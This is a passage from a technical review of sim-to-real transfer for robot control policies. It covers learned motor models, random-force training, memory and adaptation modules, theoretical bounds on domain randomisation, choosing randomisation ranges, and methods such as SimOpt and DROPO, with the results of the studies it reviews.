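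A deforming foot causes a similar problem. Real rubber squashes under load, so the force builds up gradually, and the rubber returns some of the energy as it springs back. The force on a rigid foot reaches its full value almost instantly. Lowering μ would make the foot slip sooner, but changing μ can't reproduce the rubber's deformation.

System identification can make this worse. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may be ineffective when the simulator rests on a wrong assumption, such as treating a flexible body as rigid. If the simulator does not model backlash, a fitting program may return a damping value that is too high because that value best reproduces the recorded delays. Engineers may then centre their randomisation range on the wrong value.

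One remedy is to add the missing effect to the simulator manually. For the robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote a simple backlash model that tracks the slack in each joint and suppresses a command until the slack has been taken up. They measured the slack on the real hand and varied it slightly between episodes. The size of any effect added this way can be randomised like other parameters, but someone must first notice the effect and find a formula for it.

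### Learning a model of the motors

For some motors nobody has found a good enough formula. ANYmal, the dog-sized robot that Hwangbo and colleagues used, drives each of its twelve joints through a spring, and several layers of electronics and software add delays. They replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on measurements:

1. They moved the robot's feet along wave-shaped paths of varying size and speed, disturbed the robot by hand, and recorded the torque at every joint. Less than four minutes of this gave more than a million samples.
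2. They trained the network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target angle, both now and at two moments up to 0.02 seconds earlier. The earlier readings let the network reproduce the motor's lag.
3. They placed the network in the simulator, between the policy's target angles and the rigid-body physics, and trained the walking policy there.

The network's average error was 0.74 N·m on recorded data it had not trained on, compared with 3.55 N·m for an ideal motor that delivers every torque instantly. The network's error rose to 0.97 N·m, and the ideal motor's to 5.74 N·m, on movements made by the finished walking policies, which differed from those in the training data.

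The policy trained with the learned motor model walked for five minutes on the real robot without a failure. Another policy, trained for speed, raised the robot's record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. The team also trained one policy with the ideal motor and another with a conventional motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither could take a step without falling, and the robot's limbs shook violently.

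The training procedure was otherwise identical, so the comparison also shows that randomisation did not make up for a bad motor model. Hwangbo and colleagues had varied the masses by up to 15% and the centre of mass by up to 2 cm.

The method requires torque measurements. It also treats each motor as independent, an assumption that Hwangbo and colleagues say may fail for hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply. It corrects only the motors, so errors in how the simulator models the foot and the floor remain. Still, it remains in use, for example on the four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026). Learned corrections can cover other parts of a simulator too. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one that adds missing air forces to the model of a fast drone.

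### Random forces instead of random parameters

Random forces need no model of the missing effect at all. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, left the simulator's parameters fixed and added a random force at every step. A simplified form of their equation of motion is

M a + c = τ + f_contact + f_random

where M is the mass matrix, a the acceleration, c the forces that come from motion and gravity, and τ the motor torques. The random force f_random has an average of zero. Whatever the simulator gets wrong, whether backlash or a bad friction value, appears on the real robot as an unexpected acceleration. The random forces produce unexpected accelerations during training, so the policy learns to correct for them without needing to know the cause.

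The random-force method is also easier to set up. Randomising the simulator's parameters meant choosing ranges for 31 to 67 of them, depending on the task, and took several days of tuning. The random forces had only 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours to tune.

The team compared the methods on a real seven-joint Sawyer arm. The tasks were to reach a point, push a puck to a target, and tilt a cardboard plate to slide a puck to a target on it. These are the real-world results for policies without memory.

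| Training | Reached the point | Pushed the puck to target | Slid the puck to target | Puck fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Policies trained with random forces did best at reaching and pushing. In simulation, the pushing policy trained with random parameters succeeded only 55% of the time, against 100% for the one trained with random forces, so some of its poor result on the real arm comes from not having learned the task well. Valassakis and colleagues deliberately limited the tuning, and more might have narrowed the difference. They conclude that no method was clearly the best, and recommend random forces mainly for their simplicity.

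In the sliding task, only the policy trained with random forces reached the target, but it let the puck fall in four of seven trials. The policy trained with random parameters never reached the target but also never let the puck fall, so it was the safer of the two if a falling puck is the harm to avoid.

Forces that change at every step also differ from most real errors, which tend to repeat. Backlash interrupts the torque at each reversal, and a payload constantly pulls the arm down. A policy trained with rapidly changing forces can learn to recover from small errors, but not to compensate for a constant one. In the OpenAI simulations, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomised parameters and also applied a random force to the block. This force faded by only 1% per step, so it took more than five seconds to lose half its strength, which made it closer to a steady error.

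### Humanoid walking

Recent humanoid controllers are trained with many of the same methods. Seo and colleagues used randomised physics and random pushes to train walking policies in fifteen minutes. Structural mismatch is still a problem, and the humanoid in *PolySim*, for example, mostly failed in MuJoCo.

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the American robot maker Figure, describes training one walking policy on thousands of simulated copies of the company's Figure 02 humanoid. Each copy had its own physical parameters, and the training included varied terrain, changes in the motors, trips, slips and shoves. Figure claims zero-shot transfer to the real robots.

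On the real robot, a separate control loop measures the torque at the joints and corrects it about a thousand times a second. This makes the real motors behave more like the simulated ones, so the policy has less mismatch to handle.

A video shows ten of the robots walking under the same policy with no individual adjustments, which is some evidence that the policy tolerates the small differences between robots of one model. But Figure publishes no trial counts, fall rates or randomisation ranges with its account, and a policy that made each robot fall once an hour could have produced the same video.

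## How memory lets a policy adapt, and what theory proves about transfer

A policy with memory can adapt to physical properties that stay fixed during an episode. The benefit depends on how much performance the policy loses while identifying them.

### Two floors

Suppose a legged robot takes 20 strides across a floor whose friction coefficient is either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal probability. On each stride the policy chooses a sideways push, measured as a fraction of the force pressing the foot down. A push no larger than the coefficient earns ten times its size in points, so a push of 0.8 earns 8 and a push of 0.3 earns 3. A larger push makes the foot slip and loses 10 points. The robot can't sense friction directly, and by the next stride its current readings no longer show whether the foot slipped on the last one.

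A policy without memory has to make the same choice on every stride, but one with memory can push hard once as a test, then keep pushing hard if the foot held or push gently if it slipped.

| Policy | Points at friction 0.8 | Points at friction 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes at 0.8 | 160 | −200 | −20 |
| Always pushes at 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tests once, then adapts | 160 | 47 | 103.5 |
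| Knows the friction from the start | 160 | 60 | 110 |

The best policy without memory always pushes gently. On the grippy floor this loses 5 points on every stride, so the loss grows with the length of the walk. The policy that tests the floor loses 13 points on the slippery floor, but only once, however long the walk is. It has to risk a slip to identify the floor, because gentle strides give the same sensor readings on both.

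### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers. At each step, the network combines the current observation with this list and returns an action and an updated list. The training program clears the list whenever it draws a new ξ. The designer does not specify what the network should store, but evidence about ξ stays useful until the episode ends, so reinforcement learning favours networks that keep it.

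*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a large policy of this kind from OpenAI. It had an ordinary layer of 2,048 units followed by a memory layer of 1,024 units, an LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what the network keeps and discards. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while a program widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. The team hypothesised that a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every world if the worlds vary enough, so it has to learn a general procedure for adapting.

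To look for such a procedure, the team erased the policy's memory partway through simulated runs. The policy took longer over its next moves and then sped up again, as expected if it had to relearn the properties of the hand and cube. The team also trained a second network to predict physical parameters, such as the cube's size, from the memory, and found that the memory held this information.

The two tests support each other, but neither would be convincing alone. Erasing the memory also removes any record of how the cube was just moving, and that loss could itself slow the policy. And another network may be able to extract a parameter from the memory that the policy doesn't use.

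### Teachers and adaptation modules

A recurrent policy must simultaneously learn from the reward how to infer the conditions and how to act in them. Two later designs use privileged information to separate these problems.

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a teacher and a student, as Xue and colleagues later did for their door-opening humanoid. In outline:

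1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning in randomised worlds. It receives privileged information such as the true friction, so it only has to learn how to act.
2. A student policy receives only what the real robot can sense, along with a history of recent readings. It learns to reproduce the teacher's actions, or the teacher's internal features, in the same simulated worlds.
3. The student runs on the real robot, and the teacher is no longer needed.

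A student can't learn to test the floor by imitating the teacher, because the teacher is given the friction and never tests for it. In the two-floor example, the teacher's first push is 0.8 on the grippy floor and 0.3 on the slippery one. A student trained to minimise squared error has no information yet about which floor it is on, so it outputs the average, 0.55, which slips on the slippery floor and is weaker than necessary on the grippy one. Further reinforcement learning can correct this, because it rewards the student for the results of its own actions.

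Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, has the student estimate the conditions instead of copying actions:

1. A first network, the encoder, compresses the privileged parameters into a short list of numbers called the extrinsics. The walking policy receives the extrinsics along with its current readings, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
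2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the same extrinsics from the robot's recent states and actions. All of this training takes place in simulation.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module takes the encoder's place and keeps updating its estimate as the robot walks.

*Bridging the Reality Gap*, a review of research on domain randomisation, describes the result as adaptation on the fly without real-world fine-tuning. On the robot, only the estimate of the extrinsics changes, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The extrinsics need not correspond one by one to properties such as friction or mass. If a heavy load and a weak motor require the same gait, the encoder can give them the same numbers.

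### An estimator on a real robot arm

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training such an estimator. It calls the hidden physical parameters the context. A Franka Emika Panda arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target, and the simulator varied the box's mass from 0.1 to 1 kg and its friction with the table from 0.2 to 0.8. In a harder version, the simulator also shifted the box's centre of mass by up to 4 cm either way along its length.

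The estimator turned a set of recent transitions (state, action and next state) into a short list of numbers for the policy. The team trained it in three ways: to match the true parameters, to help another network predict the next state, or to improve the policy's own objective. The baseline policy had no estimator and received only the current state, which included its last action.

The team tested each policy on the real arm with four differently filled boxes on three surfaces, five times each. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, with the best run in brackets.

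| How the estimator learned | Centre of mass not varied | Centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% (72%) | 32% (40%) |
| Matching the true parameters | 71% (82%) | 33% (40%) |
| Predicting the next state | 78% (82%) | 48% (58%) |
| Improving the policy's objective | 78% (92%) | 31% (63%) |

Predicting the next state gave the most dependable improvement. The other two methods had lower average returns than the baseline when the centre of mass varied. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports that the context-aware policies outperformed the baseline in all settings. The last method's average is low partly because one of its three training runs failed even in simulation.

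In simulation, a policy given the true parameters succeeded 95% of the time when the centre of mass varied. The baseline succeeded 68% of the time and the policy with the best estimator 78%, so estimating the parameters closed well under half of the gap between the baseline and the policy that knew them.

Iannotta and colleagues tried sets of 10 to 30 past transitions on a simulated pendulum, and the shorter sets usually did slightly better. The team suggests that a policy with a longer window has to act for more steps before its estimate is complete, and that early mistakes can matter most.

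The study doesn't include a recurrent policy, so it can't show whether an explicit estimate is better than ordinary memory.

### The simulator as a family of worlds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask how much return a randomised policy can lose on the real robot. They treat the simulator as a family of decision processes with the same states, actions and rewards. Each setting of ξ corresponds to one process, with its own rule for what happens next. An episode lasts H steps and uses a single process, which the program draws uniformly at random and doesn't reveal.

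Write ξ* for the process that represents the real robot. The quantity they bound is

Gap(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, ξ*) − J(π, ξ*)

which is the return of the best possible policy for the real robot minus the return of the policy π on the same robot. Unlike the performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues, this gap is large for a policy that falls immediately both in simulation and in reality.

All of the upper bounds need these conditions:

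- The real robot behaves exactly like one member of the family.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, though they may be enormous, and the policy observes the state in full.
- Training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest possible average return over the family.
- In every member of the family, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

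The last condition excludes permanent damage. A robot that breaks a leg cannot return to the state in which it was walking, and neither could Xu and Tran's cart after its plastic wheel broke. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

Each bound then adds a condition on the family. The bounds leave out constant factors, and the rewards are scaled so that no policy's gap can exceed H.

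| Family | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| M worlds, any two of which differ by at least δ somewhere | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M worlds, some of which may be almost identical | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many worlds, with returns that vary smoothly near the real one | D √(d H log(HN)) / p + Lε |

In the first row, S is the number of states, and δ measures how differently two worlds respond to the same action in the same state. The two floors fit this case because one hard push is enough to distinguish them. The loss then grows only with powers of log H, so it is only slightly larger for a long walk than for a short one. In the second row, the policy may never identify its world exactly, but the loss per step still shrinks as the episode gets longer.

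The third row applies when friction can take any value in a range. Here p is the probability that a random draw lands within distance ε of the real robot, L measures how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance, and d and N measure the complexity of the family. Without the smoothness condition, the gap can again grow in proportion to H.

Wider ranges weaken the guarantee because the first term of the bound is divided by p. If engineers double the ranges of ten independent parameters, the chance of drawing a world close to the real one falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the first term grows by the same factor. Actual performance may worsen much less than the bound does.

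### Why the average protects a single world

The proof starts by bounding the randomised policy's gap in any single world. If some policy has a gap of at most C in each of the M worlds, then the randomised policy's average gap is also at most C, because it has the highest average return. Its gaps therefore sum to at most M × C, and since none can be negative, no single gap can exceed M × C.

For the two floors, the policy that tests once has a gap of 0 on one floor and 13 on the other, so C is 13 and the bound is 26. The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C for more general families. When the worlds are clearly different, this policy visits the states that distinguish them, eliminates the unlikely worlds, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains.

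The factor M accounts for the possibility that the randomised policy performs badly in one world in order to do slightly better in the others. If one floor in a thousand is icy, a policy that falls on it every time has almost the same average performance as one that never does, even though the real floor may be the icy one.

These results depend on memory. Without it, a policy can't tell which world it is in, and Chen and colleagues point out that its worst-case loss may grow in proportion to H. The policy that always pushes gently on the grippy floor is a small example. They also prove that for any policy, even one with memory, there is some family in which its gap is at least of order √(DMH).

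The bounds describe how losses grow but are too loose to certify a particular robot. If M = 100, D = 50 and the missing constant is one, the second bound falls below H, the worst gap any policy could have, only after about 70 billion steps, or 47 years of continuous operation at 50 decisions a second. With two worlds, it still takes about an hour and a half.

### When the real robot is outside the family

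Suppose the real floor is polished and its friction is only 0.2. The policy that tests once slips on its first stride and infers that the friction is 0.3. It then pushes at 0.3 and slips on every later stride too, for a total of −200 points. A policy designed for this floor would push at 0.2 and earn 40. The gap is 240 points and grows by 12 with each further stride. Memory doesn't help, because training never rewarded the policy for handling a third kind of floor.

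The theorems of Chen and colleagues don't cover this case. A wider range would add a friction of 0.2 to the family, but not a structural mismatch such as backlash in the gears. Since every real robot has some structural mismatch, the first condition is never exactly true. Transfer can still succeed if the nearest simulated world is close enough to the real one, but the theorems don't fully explain that success.

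In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations, when the new environment may differ from the training environment in any way. Transfer from simulation to reality shares part of the difficulty. If the new environment leads to states that the demonstrations never covered, even unlimited demonstrations can't determine what the policy should do there.

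One method obtains a guarantee by letting the policy stop. It compares the policy with several others that fit the same demonstrations and, in the simplest version, stops it at the first disagreement. It also needs recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment. Because the guarantee covers only losses before the stop, it suits a robot arm that can halt safely. A walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride, and the guarantee doesn't cover that fall.

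### Using measurements from the real system

Two studies from 2025 use real data to choose the randomisation distribution. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider systems of the form

next state = A x + B u + noise

where x is the current state, u the action, and A and B are unknown matrices. Actions can take any value. The controller is a fixed matrix K that sets u = Kx, and the aim is to minimise a long-run average penalty on the squares of x and u. The method has three steps:

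1. Run N experiments on the real system with random actions, and estimate A and B from the results.
2. Work out the region of values for A and B that the data make plausible at a chosen confidence level.
3. Draw systems uniformly from that region, and choose the K with the lowest average penalty across them.

The excess penalty is the amount by which this controller's penalty on the real system exceeds the lowest achievable one. The main term in its bound is a constant times

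tr(W F⁻¹) / N

where F measures how informative one experiment is, W measures how much errors in the estimates raise the penalty, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Doubling the number of experiments roughly halves the bound, and apart from the constant, no method can achieve a better rate in the long run.

The theorem assumes that the real system is exactly linear, that some controller can stabilise it, that the controller observes the whole state, and that the noise is Gaussian with known strength. It also requires a minimum number of experiments, which grows with the eleventh power of a measure of how hard the system is to control and so can be impractically large.

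One of their examples shows the risk of trusting a single estimate. The state is one number, which the real system multiplies by 1.05 at each step if the controller does nothing. A controller designed for an estimated multiplier of 1.01 has a gain of K = −0.0424. On the real system, the multiplier becomes 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the state grows by about 0.8% per step without limit. A controller designed for a range of multipliers that includes 1.05 would have to correct the state more strongly, because its average penalty would be infinite if it left any appreciable share of the systems drawn from that range unstable.

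In this setting, averaging effectively rules out instability. But in a typical robot simulation, a fall deducts only a finite number of points, so a policy can fall in a few worlds and make up the lost points by moving faster in the rest.

Fujinami and colleagues also ran 500 simulations of a system with three state variables. The randomised controller stabilised it with fewer experiments than one designed for the single best estimate, and with more data it improved faster than one designed for the worst plausible case. They observed the advantage with little data but haven't been able to prove it.

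Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, start from data that someone has already recorded on the real system. They choose the distribution φ over simulator parameters that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

maximise over φ: sum over the data of log E over ξ ~ φ of P(next state | state, action, ξ)

The fitted distribution provably concentrates on the true parameters ξ* as the data grow, provided that some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real system, the simulator's predictions change continuously with those parameters, and the data contain enough information to identify them. The main theorems do not bound the return of a policy trained with the fitted distribution.

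The requirement for informative data is hard to meet in practice. If every recorded stride pushed at 0.3, friction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.8 would explain the recording equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. That set can include a narrow distribution around the wrong value, so a narrow fitted range isn't evidence that the range is right. If the real system is outside the family, the fit approaches whichever distribution explains the data best, which may still describe the robot poorly.

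In both studies, the randomisation distribution shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate, and the method becomes system identification. Randomisation therefore covers only the uncertainty due to limited data, whereas engineers also rely on it to cover simulator errors that more data won't remove. Fujinami and colleagues call this kind of robustness a key explanation for the method's success, and leave its theory to future work.

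### Do the bounds need a finite set of actions?

In their 2026 cart-pole paper, Xu and Tran write that, to their knowledge, all known bounds on the gap for domain randomisation require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. Their cart's voltage can take any value within its limits, so those bounds don't apply to it.

The claim is true of the bounds by Chen and colleagues, but not of all known results. A 2025 theorem by Fujinami and colleagues bounds the loss on the real system with continuous actions. However, it requires experiments on the real system to set the range, and it doesn't cover swinging up a pendulum because that motion is strongly nonlinear. Fickinger and colleagues also don't assume a finite set of actions, but their result doesn't bound the gap.

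Some policies have a finite set of actions. The policy for the cube-solving hand selected one of 11 settings for each of the hand's 20 driven joints. But the hand's physical state was continuous, so this case didn't meet the conditions of Chen and colleagues either.

### Expected return and the probability of harm

The bounds on transfer limit the loss of expected return or the increase in an average penalty, but neither measures the probability that a robot causes harm. In the example with two floors, the policy that tests once earns 103.5 points on average but slips in half of all crossings, while the policy that always pushes gently earns 60 and never slips. If a slip can break a leg or injure someone, the gentle policy is safer despite its lower return.

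The real robot arm provides a milder example. When the centre of mass was not varied, the best policy trained with next-state prediction had a slightly higher return than the best one whose estimator learned from the policy's objective (−297 against −302). But it missed the target in 18% of trials, compared with 8% for the other. Its return was higher because its successful pushes were quicker and its failed ones ended closer to the target.

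A bound on the gap limits the probability of a fall only if falls reliably cost return. Suppose the best policy earns the maximum possible return in every episode, and every fall takes at least F points off that maximum. Then

probability of a fall ≤ Gap / F

If F is 500 in an episode worth 1,000 points, a gap of 50 points allows a fall in up to 10% of episodes. Guaranteeing fewer than one fall per thousand episodes would require a gap under 0.5 points.

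The confidence level in the theorem of Fujinami and colleagues is the probability that the experiments produced good enough data for the bound to hold, not the probability that the system gets through a run without harm. If the reward leaves out some kind of harm, a policy with a gap of zero can still cause that harm in every episode.

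## Choosing how widely to randomise

The theorems of Chen and colleagues assume that the family of simulated worlds has already been chosen, but engineers have to decide how wide to make each parameter's range. A narrow range may exclude the real robot, while a wide one may produce a policy that is mediocre on every robot or never learns the task.

### The cost of a badly chosen range

The robot crossing a floor of unknown friction illustrates both drawbacks. As before, a sideways push no larger than the friction coefficient earns ten times its size in points, while a larger push makes the robot slip and lose 10 points. Suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the policy has no memory, and training draws friction uniformly from one of the ranges below. For each range, the best policy always pushes at the lower end, because the risk of losing points by slipping outweighs the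 extra points from a stronger push.

| Friction range in training | Push the policy learns | Points per stride on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 | −10 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

A policy trained at exactly 0.5 would earn 5 points per stride. The real floor falls just outside the first range, so the robot slips on every stride. The policy trained on the widest range never slips here, but it earns less than half of the available points. A policy with memory could recover some of the lost points by testing the floor.

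Wide ranges can also prevent learning. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's position from side to side. The policy learned the task when the standard deviation was 2 cm, but at 10 cm it reached the handle and never opened the drawer. When the cabinet's position varied in all three directions, the policy didn't even learn to reach the handle at any standard deviation above 2 cm.

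In another task, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. Randomising over a wide range produced many simulated worlds in which the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. No policy can succeed in such worlds, so training in them is wasted. The drawer policies were small networks given a fixed amount of training, and larger ones trained for longer might have handled more variation.

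### Measuring the robot or widening the range

Time on the real robot is scarce, and a team can use it to measure parameters or do without measurements and randomise more widely. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared these choices on a pendulum driven by a motor. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real machine. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while an engineer without measurements would have assumed 1.0 for both. Each trial went as follows:

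1. The program applied random torques to the hidden pendulum in up to 50 measurement runs and recorded its speed with added noise.
2. It tried 3,721 combinations of mass and length and kept the one that best predicted the speed one step later.
3. It trained a policy for 75,000 steps, drawing a new mass and length for each episode from a range around the estimate. The range extended from 0% to 50% either side.
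4. It ran the policy zero-shot on the hidden pendulum for 20 episodes.

Rizvi and Tomar repeated this ten times for each combination of measurement and width. The returns are negative because each step subtracts a penalty, so values closer to zero are better.

| Measurement runs | Mass and length in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed values only | −771 |
| 0 | Up to 50% either side of the assumed values | −764 |
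| 0 | 0.3 to 3.0 for both | −749 |
| 5 | Estimated values only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimated values only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimated values only | −337 |

Ten measurement runs recovered almost all of the lost return. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 included the pendulum's true values, but training on it did no better than training on the wrong assumed values, within the variation between training runs. Once any measurements were available, widening the range around the estimate lowered the return, by 165 to 198 points for a range of 50% either side and by 18 to 35 points for 20%.

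Rizvi and Tomar attribute the widest range's poor result to training one policy for every plausible pendulum, which makes it mediocre on any particular one. They used a standard learning algorithm that normally has no memory, so the policy probably couldn't work out the pendulum's mass and length while running. They acknowledge that 75,000 steps may be too few for a wide range, so some of the poor result could come from unfinished training.

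The estimates weren't very accurate, partly because the sensor noise biased the fit. The combined error in mass and length was 1.12 before any measurement and still averaged 0.64 after 50 runs. The policy only needed values that were closer to the true ones than the assumed values were.

Randomising around the assumed values raised the return significantly in one case, when the true values were further away, at 2.5 and 2.0, and there were no measurements. The widest of these ranges stopped at 1.5, so it never included the real pendulum's values, but it extended towards them. With 50 measurement runs, the widest range again lowered the return, by 235 points. When the true values were close to the assumed ones, wide ranges were harmful even without measurements.

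These results come from conditions that favour measuring the parameters. Only two were unknown, and both simulators used the same equations, so some values of those two made the simulators match exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide randomisation to be more valuable on real robots, because a simulator's equations don't fully match a real robot's dynamics. The figure of ten runs is also specific to this pendulum. About five runs were enough with half the sensor noise, and closer to fifty were needed with twice the noise. Applying random torques to a real robot could also damage it, a risk that the number of runs doesn't reflect.

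### Widening the range as the policy improves

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomisation, which removes the need to choose ranges by hand. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and for the policy both start at a single calibrated value. A program then moves the limits during training:

1. It picks one parameter at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws the other parameters from their current ranges.
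2. It runs the policy in that world and records how many targets the hand reaches.
3. When it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, the limit moves back in.
4. Between these tests, the policy trains in worlds drawn entirely from the current ranges.

The final ranges therefore depend on what the policy can handle in simulation, not on how much real hands or cubes vary. By the end of training, gravity in the cube simulation ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although it is about 9.8 m/s² in any laboratory.

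The method needs real measurements only for its starting values. OpenAI calibrated the simulated hand by sending the same commands to it and the real hand and comparing their joint positions, but calibrated the cube only roughly.

Widening the ranges does not reveal a structural mismatch between simulation and reality, because both thresholds are based on performance in simulation. The OpenAI team had to find and model missing effects themselves. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulation so that each finger would bend like the real one, which improved performance significantly. They also used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulation, hoping to cover effects they had not modelled.

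Gradual widening also makes training faster. The team took the ranges from four stages of an automatic run and trained new policies from scratch on each set, keeping the ranges fixed. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and the automatic run improved much faster than any of these policies. The drawer-opening policies may have failed partly because they were trained on the full variation from the beginning.

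The cleanest comparison used the older task of turning a block. The team trained one policy with the manually chosen ranges from their 2018 project and another with automatic ranges, each for about 14 days with the same network and settings. In simulated tests that used the manual ranges, the manual policy reached an average of 42.5 targets out of a possible 50, and the automatic policy reached 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials, so the simulated score would have been a poor guide to which policy to deploy.

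For the cube, the team gave every policy the same 43 moves, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is about as hard as solving it. Ordinary software computed the sequence, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. Each row of the table covers ten real trials.

| Training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Success with 15 face turns | Success with all 26 |
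|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the last column is close to the worst case. Its results also rest on very few successes. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

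With equal training, neither the manual nor the automatic ranges produced a policy that could finish even half the sequence. The successful policies trained for months on more computers, while the team kept changing the simulator, the network and the training settings, so the table can't show how much of their success came from wider ranges. The results are from 2019, but the approach is still in use, for example in *EigenDEXplore* (2026).

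### Refitting the range from real runs

Automatic widening uses no evidence about which simulated worlds resemble the real one. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, gets this evidence by running each new policy on the robot. Its randomisation distribution φ is Gaussian, with a mean and a spread for each parameter and correlations between parameters.

1. A policy trains on a fairly narrow starting distribution.
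2. The team runs it three times on the real robot and records what the sensors can measure, such as joint angles and the position of the peg.
3. The program runs the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds drawn from φ. For each world it computes D, the difference between the simulated and real recordings.
4. It moves φ towards the worlds with small differences. A limit on the size of each update keeps the new worlds close to the ones in which the policy trained.
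5. The policy trains on the new distribution, and the process returns to step 2.

Within each round, the program approximately solves

minimise over φ: E over ξ ~ φ of D(simulated run in ξ, real run)

with the policy held fixed.

On a real two-armed ABB Yumi, the first policy missed the hole with the swinging peg. After two rounds, or six real runs, the policy put the peg in the hole in 90% of 20 trials. In the drawer task, one finger of a Franka Panda arm at first pushed so hard against the handle that it forced the gripper open. After one round, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

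A narrow range of randomisation can replace a wide one if it is adjusted between rounds of training. In a simulated test by Chebotar and colleagues, SimOpt took three rounds to adjust to a cabinet shifted by 15 cm and five rounds to adjust to a shift of 22 cm. Covering such shifts by randomisation alone would have required a standard deviation of at least 10 cm, and training had failed at that width.

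SimOpt requires running policies on the real robot before they work, although it doesn't require fully measuring the real scene or computing a reward on the robot. Those early runs are acceptable when an arm swings a light peg, but a legged robot could fall, and a heavy arm could hit something.

If the simulator has the wrong structure, the difference D never reaches zero, and wrong parameter values can partly compensate for the missing effect, as damping can for backlash. Parameters can also compensate for each other. Chebotar and colleagues found that the fitted damping and compliance of the joints (how far they give under load) were correlated, because more of one could offset too much of the other. A close match therefore doesn't establish that either value is right. The match may also get worse when the policy starts to move the robot differently, which is one reason to collect new runs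 in every round.

### Fitting the range to recorded data

*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) avoids running unfinished policies on the robot by using recordings from any safe source, such as an existing policy or a person guiding the arm by hand.

1. The team records states and actions on the real robot and makes a first guess at the mean and spread of each parameter.
2. The program draws many parameter settings from this distribution.
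3. For each recorded moment, it puts the simulator into the recorded state, applies the recorded actions under every setting, and notes the states that follow.
4. It computes how probable the real next state is, given the simulated ones.
5. It adjusts the means and spreads to raise this probability over the whole recording, and returns to step 2.
6. When the fit stops improving, a policy trains on the final distribution.

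For a state that is a single number, the score in step 4 is, apart from a constant,

−½ [ log v + (s̄ − s)² / v ]

where s is the real next state, s̄ is the average of the simulated next states and v is their variance. Suppose that no parameter setting can bring s̄ closer to s than some error e. The score is then highest at v = e², so an error that the simulator can't remove makes the distribution wider. A method that minimises the average squared distance between simulated and real states behaves differently. That distance is e² + v, which is smallest at v = 0, so the distribution shrinks to a single point however wrong the simulator is.

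Tiboni and colleagues tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the simulator could reproduce the recordings exactly, DROPO estimated the masses of all four body parts correctly, with almost no spread. Then they made the torso 1 kg too light and kept that error fixed during the fit. DROPO gave the other three masses standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg. Policies trained on this distribution did almost as well as one trained on the robot with its true masses, while policies trained using DROID, a least-squares method, did much worse.

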